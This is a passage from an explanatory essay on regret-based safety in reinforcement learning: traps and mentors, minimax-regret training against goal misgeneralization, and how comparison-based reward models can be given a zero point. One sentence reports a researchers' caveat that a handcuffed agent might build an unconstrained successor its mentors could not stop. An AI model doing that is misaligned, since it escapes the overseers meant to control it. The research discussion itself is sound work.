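We could instead compare both policies from the start, but then no agent can keep its regret low in every possible world without outside help. Suppose the pit may be on either side of the junction, and nothing there shows which. A robot that turns left with probability q has an expected regret of 1,000 · (1 − q) if the pit is on the right and 1,000 · q if it is on the left. At least one of these is 500 or more. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the average regret per step never approaches zero in both worlds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement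 Learning*, uses a similar pair of worlds to show that even when only a few environments are possible, there may be no algorithm with low regret in all of them.

Knowing one safe action does not solve the problem either. Plaut and colleagues add a third, safe action that keeps the agent where it is and earns no reward. The robot could wait at the junction forever without harm, but it would not learn which way to turn by waiting.

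Most theory therefore avoids the problem by assumption. Some results require that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. Others return the agent to the start after each episode, or treat earlier mistakes as given. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in this last sense, if designed for a broad enough range of environments, explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering a trap is harmless in a simulation but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

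### Optimal from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied agents that know nothing about their environment except that a computer program could generate it. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(h) − V(h) approaches 0 as the history h grows longer

Here V(h) is the future reward the agent earns after history h, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the most any policy could earn after the same history. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap V*(h) − V(h), averaged over time, approach zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

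Both definitions start from the agent's own history, so, as Lattimore and Hutter remark, an agent would count as optimal even if it led itself into a "hell" it could not escape. They think this is probably unavoidable for learners in worlds with traps. The robot meets the standard from its second step onwards.

Even so, strong asymptotic optimality is too demanding for any agent that always responds to the same history in the same way, at least under the usual ways of discounting. The proof uses an agent with two buttons:

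1. In one world, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. An agent that becomes optimal here must eventually stop pressing "down" for long stretches.
2. Another world is identical, except that a long enough stretch of "down" after that time makes "down" pay 1 forever.
3. The agent never completes such a stretch, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the world with the hidden prize its value is at most 1/2, while a policy that kept pressing "down" would have a value of at least 3/4.

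This argument need not apply to agents that explore at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes one such agent, Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts the future at a constant rate.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Another way to judge a policy is to look at all environments together. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This comparison begins at the start, so driving into a pit counts in full. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all the environments that a computer program could generate:

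1. Take any policy, however foolish, and suppose that a rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.
2. The two policies must choose different actions after some history.
3. Construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history and then looks at the next action. If it is the foolish policy's action, the environment pays 1 forever. Otherwise it pays 0 forever.
4. A program can generate this environment, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment therefore belongs to the class.
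5. The foolish policy earns more there than its rival, which contradicts the first step.

A robot that drives into every pit it sees is Pareto optimal across all conceivable environments, because in some of them the pits are full of treasure. The larger the class of environments, the easier it is for an agent to be Pareto optimal.

Giving less weight to far-fetched worlds would avoid this, but somebody has to choose the weights. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises its expected reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A program's length, and therefore its weight, depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter construct weights under which AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to permanent zero reward. As long as that policy earns something, AIXI never departs from it. With such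 weights, it might keep predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right, and still be making the best choices by its own beliefs.

### Why a thorough explorer ends up destroyed

Leike and Hutter conclude that weak asymptotic optimality is the only one of the standards they review that is neither trivial, impossible nor dependent on the choice of weights. They doubt that it is a good standard, since an agent can meet it by entering traps. Cohen and colleagues go further and prove that asymptotically optimal agents will be either destroyed or incapacitated, if no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. For the strong version, the argument runs as follows:

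1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times in a situation that keeps recurring.
2. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. In that world the agent keeps falling short of the best value, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action again and again.
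4. If one of these has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

If each try carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It avoids eventual destruction only if it permanently loses access to the means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has such means.

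As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. He was right not to jump, though an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

The theorem covers only agents that are guaranteed to succeed eventually in every computable environment, so it does not imply that every learning system will destroy itself. An agent can lack this guarantee. AIXI, for instance, may stop exploring once it judges that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But an agent that stops exploring has to rely on what it already believes, and AIXI's beliefs depend on its initial weights.

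### Learning from someone who knows the way

A mentor who already avoids the traps can teach the agent what it cannot safely find out for itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it defers approaches zero over time.

In tests, Mentee acted on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It let the mentor act on about 7 per cent of steps. In the long run, Mentee is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor would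 do from Mentee's own position. Even with this guarantee, Mentee could enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

#### An action the mentor might take

Kosoy's guarantee applies from the beginning and compares the agent with the optimal policy. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves, and it drops any that become very improbable. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

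This works because Kosoy assumes the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The mentor must also have some minimum probability of taking the best action in every state, but can otherwise perform poorly. If no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random meets these conditions, and the agent learns to do much better than the mentor.

If H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent, the limit on its regret grows in proportion to H^(3/4), and the typical number of requests for help grows no faster than H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long raises the limit on regret by a factor of 1,000, which is a tenth as much regret per step, and allows up to about ten times as many requests. The theorem requires that the true hypothesis be on the list and that there be finitely many states and actions.

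#### Staying close to the mentor's path

Plaut and colleagues don't use the list of hypotheses. They compare the agent with its mentor from the same starting state and split the regret into two parts. The first is how much worse it is to be where the agent is than where the mentor would be, if the mentor chose the actions in both places. The second is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the places the agent reaches. If the mentor turns left, the robot's 1,000 points of regret divide into 999 for being in the wrong place and 1 for the wrong action.

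The second part is the lenient comparison from the middle row of the table. Plaut and colleagues show that it can still limit the full regret if it is small enough and covers more than the reward. They require that the agent's total shortfall along its own path approach zero for a wide range of payoffs. One such payoff is the probability that the next step lands in any given set of states, such as those outside the pit. An agent that meets this requirement must stay close to the mentor's path. If d is the largest total shortfall for any of these payoffs, then

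regret from the start ≤ (T + 1) · d

Over 1,000 steps, a shortfall of 0.001 limits the regret to about 1. A shortfall of 1, like the robot's, gives a limit of 1,001, which is too high to rule anything out.

The algorithm that meets the requirement comes from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. It queries the mentor at random moments to learn the mentor's policy, and also whenever it has not seen the mentor take the intended action in a similar enough state. The method assumes that what the mentor does in one state has nearly the same effect in a similar one. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

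The guaranteed rate of learning is also slow when a state has many features. With n features, the upper bound on average regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many steps with one feature, but about two million times as many with ten. Real systems may learn much faster than this worst case. Still, the proof shows only that caution and high reward are compatible in principle. It doesn't establish that a surgical robot could achieve both within its working life.

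#### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is pessimistic about anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that a new plan could improve its rewards only slightly but could make them much worse.

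When the agent's estimate of its future value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, this happens if the agent assigns a 0.2 per cent chance to receiving the worst reward forever. The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor so that it can learn. The probability of starting such a period is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. This comparison also starts from the agent's own history, so an agent sitting in a pit could satisfy this guarantee alone. A separate safety theorem addresses the danger of entering one. If a short program can recognise a catastrophe and L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause that catastrophe before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the program doubles the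 L that the proof requires.

No computer could run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. Its caution also keeps it from doing harmless new things, including things beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop it.

### No better than the mentor

| Method | Compared with | Comparison starts from | What the proof needs from the mentor |
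|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | The mentor | The agent's own history | A policy among those the agent considers possible |
| Delegative learning | The optimal policy | The start | Avoids every trap and sometimes takes the best action |
| Asking for help | The mentor | The start | A policy simple enough to learn |
| Golden Handcuffs | The best mentor | The agent's own history | For safety, never causes the catastrophe |

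Comparing the robot with the mentor from the start solves the problem of the pit only if the mentor would have avoided the pit. If the mentor also turns right at the junction, a robot that copies it has zero regret by every measure, even though the robot spends 999 steps in the pit.

The relation is simple when the comparison starts from the beginning:

agent's average reward = mentor's average reward − regret(T)/T

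If the mentor averages 0.70 and the regret per step is 0.05, the agent averages 0.65, which is above the helpline's threshold of 0.6. Low regret therefore gives an absolute guarantee if someone has separately established that the mentor is good enough. The guarantee covers only average performance, and it holds only if the rewards measure what matters.

A mentor's good record may not carry over to the moments when the agent needs help. For example, a surgeon who never causes a certain complication may have no experience treating it when a robot causes it and then hands over the operation. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a version of this worry, since each mentor in their setup has to start from the situation that the agent and the other mentors have created.

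### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Developers can also use regret to decide what an agent practises. In unsupervised environment design, a second program, the adversary, chooses training levels, such as mazes, to maximise the agent's regret, while the agent tries to minimise it. If neither can improve any further, the agent has a minimax regret policy, which applies Savage's rule to a whole course of behaviour. Regret is measured from the start of each level, and because training usually takes place in a simulation, a fatal mistake ends only that attempt.

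An adversary that minimized the agent's reward would choose impossible mazes, from which the agent could learn nothing. Maximizing regret instead avoids this, because even the best policy fails in an impossible maze, so the agent's regret there is zero. This also means that an agent can have zero regret in a maze and never reach the goal.

#### When the largest regret cannot be reduced

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* how this kind of training can stall. In one of their examples, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. It can only guess, so however much it practises, its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 on each maze. The agent could improve on ordinary mazes, but its regret there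 is never more than 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes and the agent hardly practises on the others.

Another experiment had 64 levers, only one of them correct. On some levels the agent could see which one, and the reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one. On the rest the answer was hidden, and the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing when the answer is hidden has an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. An agent can therefore fail every level with a visible answer without raising its largest regret. After standard regret-based training, the agent's choices were close to random even when it could see the answer.

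Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots to walk. Some levels disturbed the robot's movements, and others required an arbitrary action that the robot could not have known. The table gives scores for walking without disturbances, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | Standard regret-based training | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
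| Walker | 126 | 344 |

The refined method first finds a minimax regret policy. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels, minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels, and repeats the process. The largest regret overall stays the same, but the agent now learns to walk and to pull the lever it can see.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to expose the problem, and say it had caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that developers usually have only rough estimates of regret, so the adversary settles less firmly on the hopeless levels.

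#### When the same criterion helps

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of training to mitigate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's example, a mouse learning to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead.

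Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes and elsewhere in the rest, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best average reward. Training to maximise average reward may well stop at this behaviour, since it rarely finds the exact optimum. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes after training, and going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those 90 per cent, the mouse's average reward falls more than 0.72 short of the best.

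An adversary that looks for high regret would choose the rare mazes during training, because the corner-seeking mouse does worst there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the largest regret to within 0.01 of its minimum, the mouse will be within 0.01 of the best average reward for any later mix of the same mazes. In their grid-world experiments, training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases, with the more advanced methods failing less often.

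#### What makes the difference

The mouse can see the maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze. In the T-shaped mazes the minimum is 1, and a policy that achieves it exactly can still have any regret up to 1 in the ordinary mazes. Regret in the ordinary mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the guarantee places no limit on how badly the policy does there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result for agents that cannot see everything must also allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid.

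A developer who wants to rely on minimax regret therefore needs to know how large the unavoidable regret is. If it is close to zero, the agent is close to the best possible on every level. If even one level has a large unavoidable regret, the agent may be incompetent on all the others.

The guarantee for the mouse also requires that training can include mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and that the reward is correct in them. If a faulty scoring program also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, going there would produce no regret, so regret would not lead the adversary to choose those mazes.

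## Why ask for comparisons, and how can they be given a zero point?

Regret-based training needs a correct reward, but no program reliably scores medical advice or short stories, so developers ask people or other models to judge the answers. A judge can score each answer or choose the better of two. Although choices leave the zero point undetermined, developers mostly collect them, for some good reasons.

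### Differences that scores hide

Two annotators can think equally well of an answer and still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. If they only have to pick the better of two answers, they don't need to agree on what a 3 means.

Choices can also reveal smaller differences than ratings can. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study for NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate each of two responses on a five-point scale, then choose the better one and mark how much better it was. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. A developer trying to make a good model slightly better needs to see such differences.

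The annotators' choices were not very consistent initially. Agreement was 0.489, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it reached 0.878 only after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. Training on choices also gave no clear advantage over training on ratings. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best model trained only on choices scored 92.7. A model trained on ratings first and then on choices scored 93.7. RewardBench checks only the order of the scores, so it would not show any benefit from a fixed scale.

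There is also a statistical argument for direct comparisons. If a judge scores two answers separately, the difference between the scores contains two errors. If these errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. A direct comparison is more reliable if its noise is lower than that. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of noise in a language model, Qwen3-14B, which judged creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. The paper reports 4.5 times as much noise in rankings based on scores as in direct comparisons.

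That figure comes from pairs that the experts graded one point apart. The other pairs give different ratios:

| Gap between expert grades | Comparisons the judge got right | Noise from scores ÷ noise in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 63.5% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 1.4 |

Even the comparisons were not much better than tossing a coin. In the first row, the scores were 4.5 times as noisy as the comparisons, which means getting about 51 per cent of pairs right instead of 55. The ratio is large because the judge's scores hardly tracked quality. When the experts' grade rose by one point, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 of a point on average. Zhao and colleagues divide by this number to put the noise on the experts' scale, so a value near zero makes the result very large. They have shown that one fairly small model was nearly useless at scoring creative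 writing and slightly better at comparing it, but a more accurate judge could give a very different ratio.

They also trained a model on comparisons with a changing pool of opponents. After 500 steps, it won 51.2 per cent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, while a model trained on scores won 49.0 per cent. But those scores came from a different judge, a Bradley–Terry reward model, so they had no fixed zero either.

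### Differences that comparisons exaggerate

Sensitivity to small differences is a drawback when the differences do not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that a language model had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it switched to the rewritten one about 35 per cent of the time. When it scored them separately, the result changed only 9 per cent of the time. All four judges they tested showed this pattern.

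In another test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges could declare a tie but did so in at most 7.3 per cent of comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in at least 84.6 per cent of cases.

Scores might be stable only because they are coarse. Zhao and colleagues' judge gave a 3 about 42 per cent of the time, and a judge like that would be hard to sway with flattery or anything else. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested good answers against answers that broke one or more instructions. When they made the bad answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it had broken only one or two instructions, while scores remained about as accurate.

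The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A judge can count paragraphs in each answer separately, but it has nothing as definite to check in a short story. Both studies used models as judges, so their results may not apply to human judges.

Comparisons can also force a choice where a person has no preference. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that someone who has to choose between answers they cannot compare may choose differently the next time. An AI system that learns from those choices would infer that the person is irrational. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that the usual score-based models are a special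 case of a broader model of choice. In that special case, people are never indifferent between two answers or torn between them.

### Judges who grade

Voting theorists have a related dispute about whether voters should rank candidates. In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki argue that voters and juries should instead grade every candidate in a shared vocabulary, such as "excellent", "good" and "inadequate". Under their method, majority judgment, a candidate's final grade is the median, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of judges is even. A majority therefore thinks the candidate deserves at least that grade. The final grades determine the ranking, and a further rule breaks ties.

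They object that rankings throw away too much. Second place on a ballot can mean high esteem or very low esteem, and a ranking method treats the two alike. The loss matters even with two candidates, as this version of one of their examples shows:

| Share of voters | Grade for the first candidate | Grade for the second candidate | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Good | Pass | First |
| 35% | Good | Bad | First |
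| 35% | Pass | Good | Second |
| 25% | Bad | Pass | Second |

The second candidate wins 60 per cent of the votes, but the first has more "good" grades (40 per cent against 35) and fewer "bad" ones (25 per cent against 35).

Their favourite evidence comes from figure skating. At the 1997 men's European Championships, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third until Vlascenko performed. Vlascenko finished only sixth, but his performance made Candeloro and Zagorodniuk swap places. The judges had given each skater a number, which the rules then converted into rankings, because ranking the skaters directly would have been too difficult. Grading twenty answers is likewise no harder than comparing them, though comparing may be easier when there are only two.

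Balinski and Laraki prove that a method can avoid such swaps, where a third candidate reverses the order of two others, only if it ignores who gave which grade and uses just the set of grades each candidate received. The proof assumes that the method treats voters and candidates equally and never produces a cycle.

One reason to prefer the median to the average is that it is harder to manipulate. At a 2001 skating championship, any one of the nine judges could have changed the averages enough to put the top six skaters in that judge's preferred order. With the median, judges have less influence. If a skater's median is 10.8, a judge who has already given a higher score cannot increase the median by raising that score.

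*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) disputes parts of the case for Majority Judgement but calls the fixed set of grades the method's most important improvement. Paris has used a version of the method since 2020 to choose projects for its participatory budget, according to *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023).

Grades would help the health helpline too. If most doctors graded policy C, "see the family doctor tomorrow", as "inadequate", it would keep that grade even if it ranked above the other policies. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. Wine tasters and skating judges have carefully defined scales and shared benchmarks, which annotators who have read a few pages of guidelines may lack.

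### A button for rejecting everything

A developer can keep the ease of comparisons and still get an absolute signal by adding an outside option, the choice to reject every response on offer. Rho and Lee base their reward model on this idea, which they take from the economist Daniel McFadden's theory of choice. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each answer y to a prompt x has a utility, and the annotator perceives it with some random error. Rejecting everything also has a utility, C(x), which is the annotator's threshold for that prompt. The annotator picks whichever option seems best.
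2. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. With two answers and no outside option, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Define the reward R(x, y) as the answer's utility minus C(x), so that rejection has a reward of zero. The chance of choosing answer y is then e^R(x, y) / (1 + S), where S is the sum of e^R over all the answers shown. The chance of rejecting everything is 1 / (1 + S).
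4. Divide the first chance by the second and take the logarithm:

R(x, y) = log( P(choose y) / P(reject all) )

An answer's reward is therefore the log-odds that annotators choose it over rejecting every answer. The reward is positive if they choose the answer more often than they reject everything, and negative if they choose it less often. Adding the same amount to every answer's utility now changes the votes, because the threshold stays fixed.

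The stroke and sunburn calls, whose pairwise votes were identical, show the effect. Suppose annotators see all three answers at once, with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 5:

| Annotator's choice | Stroke call | Sunburn call |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5.7% | 16.7% |
| Second answer | 9.4% | 27.6% |
| Third answer | 15.5% | 45.5% |
| Reject all | 69.4% | 10.2% |

Among the annotators who pick an answer, 51 per cent pick the third on both calls. The rejections distinguish the two cases, giving the third answer a reward of −1.5 on the stroke call and +1.5 on the sunburn call. The auditor can tell the sign without knowing β.

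An outside option does not improve the ranking itself. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a small model that matches a text to one of several listed options, and notes that the model's fixed zero can improve only the decision to abstain. A rejection category that the model learned from the same examples gave most of the same benefit.

### Throwing the rejections away

Some developers have already collected this signal and discarded it. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses were too bad for a preference between them to be meaningful, but Wang and colleagues excluded those labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule for a successor dataset of more than 40,000 examples. Three to five people judged each example, and it was removed if even one of them answered "neither".

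This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which answer is better, since a choice between two useless answers provides little information. But it removes the only votes that could have set the zero point.

Removing only some of the rejections also distorts the rewards. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data when one option is much more common, and they give a formula for the resulting error. If a developer drops half of the rejections, every reward rises by log 2, or about 0.69, so an answer with a true reward of −0.5 would appear acceptable. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the model needs better training.

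*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gets a similar signal from ordinary pairs by making abstention one of the candidate responses. When the documents supplied with a legal question do not contain the answer, abstaining beats any attempt to answer. Two attempts count as a tie, and the developers discard ties, so the reward model is never trained to prefer the less bad of two answers when the right response was to abstain.

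### Thirty-two drafts of a film review

Rho and Lee tested their model on best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N drafts. They count a false acceptance when the winning draft has a positive score from the reward model but a negative true score.

The danger is greatest on hard prompts, where the system seldom writes anything acceptable. Suppose every draft is unacceptable and the reward model has a 5 per cent chance of rating each one acceptable, independently of the others. The chance of a false acceptance rises from 5 per cent with one draft to 81 per cent with 32.

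Their remedy is to raise the bar as the number of drafts grows. Let F(r) be the share of drafts on hard prompts that the reward model scores at r or below. The bar for N drafts, τ, solves

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The bar rises with the number of drafts, so that the best of N drafts has the same chance of clearing it as a single draft has of scoring above zero. If 90 per cent of drafts score below zero, for example, the bar for 32 drafts must be higher than the scores of 99.7 per cent of drafts. The system writes 16 drafts and returns the best one if it clears the bar for 16. Otherwise, it writes 16 more and checks the best of all 32 against the higher bar for 32. If that draft fails too, the system can decline to answer.

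The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone from the opening words of negative ones. False acceptances rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32, although the average quality of the winning draft improved. The calibrated rule cut the 210 false acceptances to 63, a reduction of 70 per cent.

| Result with up to 32 drafts | Bar at zero | Calibrated bar |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
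| Unacceptable but passed | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable and stopped | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable but stopped | 74 | 548 |

(The counts add up to 2,000 in each column, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.)

The first column also uses the outside option, since the bar at zero depends on it, but that bar still let through 54 per cent of the unacceptable winners. Most of the improvement therefore came from the stricter bar. But with the stricter bar, the system would have declined in 44 per cent of cases, and in 62 per cent of those it already had an acceptable draft. Declining that often may be reasonable for a medical helpline with staff to take over, but probably not for a tool that writes film reviews.

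The experiment was also small and favourable to the method. The language model had 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and all the training ran on a single modest graphics processor. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, scored each draft, and Rho and Lee added random errors of exactly the kind that their theory assumes. They also set the outside option to zero on every prompt, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when the threshold varies.

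Real annotators may not behave like the simulated one. The formula treats errors on different answers as independent, so it predicts that people become much less likely to reject everything as the list grows. By this formula, an annotator who saw only C's advice on the stroke call would reject it 82 per cent of the time, but one who saw twenty differently worded versions of it would reject them all 18 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe of anyone who recognised a stroke. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar answers need a more complicated model of the errors.

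A related weakness is that the calibration relies on the reward model's own scores. If the reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of bad answer, those answers inflate the measured share of good drafts, and the bar ends up too low.

### Labels on single answers

The outside option asks annotators to judge a whole set of answers. Other methods collect an absolute judgement about each answer separately.

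Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains separate models to score how helpful and how harmful answers are. The reward model learns helpfulness from comparisons. The cost model learns harmfulness from comparisons and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so the labels fix the zero point while the comparisons set the distances between answers. The developer then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average score from the cost model at or below a limit such as zero.

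This is an absolute standard, and it can rule out every policy in a class. But the limit applies to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so a policy that gives a seriously harmful answer one time in ten could pass.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, does not use comparisons. It needs only each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable, and a developer can collect these labels from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The labels are absolute, but the score that KTO trains is relative. It measures how much more likely the model has become to give an answer than it was at the start, and compares that with the average for the model's own answers. The baseline therefore moves with the model. If an answer scores above the baseline, its probability has risen more than is typical for the model,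 but the answer may still be unacceptable.

The labels may not be absolute either. Rho and Lee note that researchers often treat the winner of a comparison as "desirable", even though it was only judged better than the loser. A developer who converted the helpline's votes this way would label C's advice desirable because it beat B's.

### Rubrics with a pass mark

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For the stroke call, the questions might be whether the answer tells the caller to ring for an ambulance, whether it tells them to do so at once, and whether it explains why. A judge who could not score an answer from 1 to 7 may find each of these questions easy.

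In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to choose training pairs for a model that answers questions about images. Language models wrote a checklist for each question, with some criteria marked as essential. Another model then gave each answer full, partial or no credit on every criterion. The preferred answer in a pair needed full credit on all the essential criteria, except that it could get partial credit on one. The rejected answer had to fail an essential criterion or get only partial credit on at least two.

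Under such a rule, none of the helpline's three original answers could be preferred, because none mentions an ambulance. The stroke call would contribute no training pairs until somebody supplied a better answer.

Training on these pairs raised the average score on three benchmarks from 81.14 to 82.69. Training on pairs chosen only by whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.82. The rubrics also raised one judge's average accuracy on five tests of preference judgements from 71.73 to 74.83, although the judge did slightly worse on one of them.

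The rubric also gave the judge more detailed criteria and required a minimum gap between the two answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pass mark. Yu and colleagues trained the final model with a form of DPO, which trains a model only on which of two answers is better. The pass mark improved the training data, but the trained model cannot apply it to a new answer. To judge new answers against the pass mark, the developer would have to keep using the rubric and the judge after training.

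A rubric is also only as good as its list of criteria. If the stroke rubric left out calling an ambulance and listed politeness as essential, C's advice could pass.

### Whose threshold is it?

In each of these methods, annotators or authors choose the zero point. In Rho and Lee's model the threshold varies from prompt to prompt, which they regard as realistic because people tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't in a factual answer. But a reward of 1 may then reflect different levels of quality on different prompts. If annotators expect little from a chatbot on difficult medical questions, the threshold will be lowest where a mistake does the most harm. The threshold can also change over time, as it did when Arena voters became more likely to reject both answers even though the models had not changed.

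The wording of the question also matters. Balinski and Laraki cite a poll taken a month before the 2007 French presidential election, in which 36 per cent of respondents said they personally wished Ségolène Royal to win, but 53 per cent said they could vote for her. Similarly, an annotator who may reject "invalid" answers sets a different threshold from one who may reject "unhelpful" answers, and an annotator who isn't given a precise question has to make one up.

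Groups of annotators can differ too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators mostly called an answer "better", while another company's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences, but the second group also had different and perhaps easier prompts. A threshold estimated from one group might not suit the other.

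Questions can also be unlike any in a model's training data. The prototype in *ZeroPoint* sometimes found a weak match for a text unrelated to its task. The fixed zero alone did not detect this, but a separate measure of the text's distance from familiar examples did.

The most serious problem is that annotators can accept an answer they should reject. Suppose each annotator sees only C's advice and accepts or rejects it, and six in ten accept it because they do not recognise the signs of a stroke. The reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, and a positive reward marks the advice as acceptable. Asking ten thousand more people like them would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be positive. The median grade would be wrong for the same reason. Confident wording could make matters worse, since it swayed the model judges in Tripathi and colleagues' tests even when the facts stayed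 the same. To set the zero for this call, the helpline needs annotators who can recognise a stroke, or a rubric written by someone who can.

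## What has happened when models were judged or trained by comparison?

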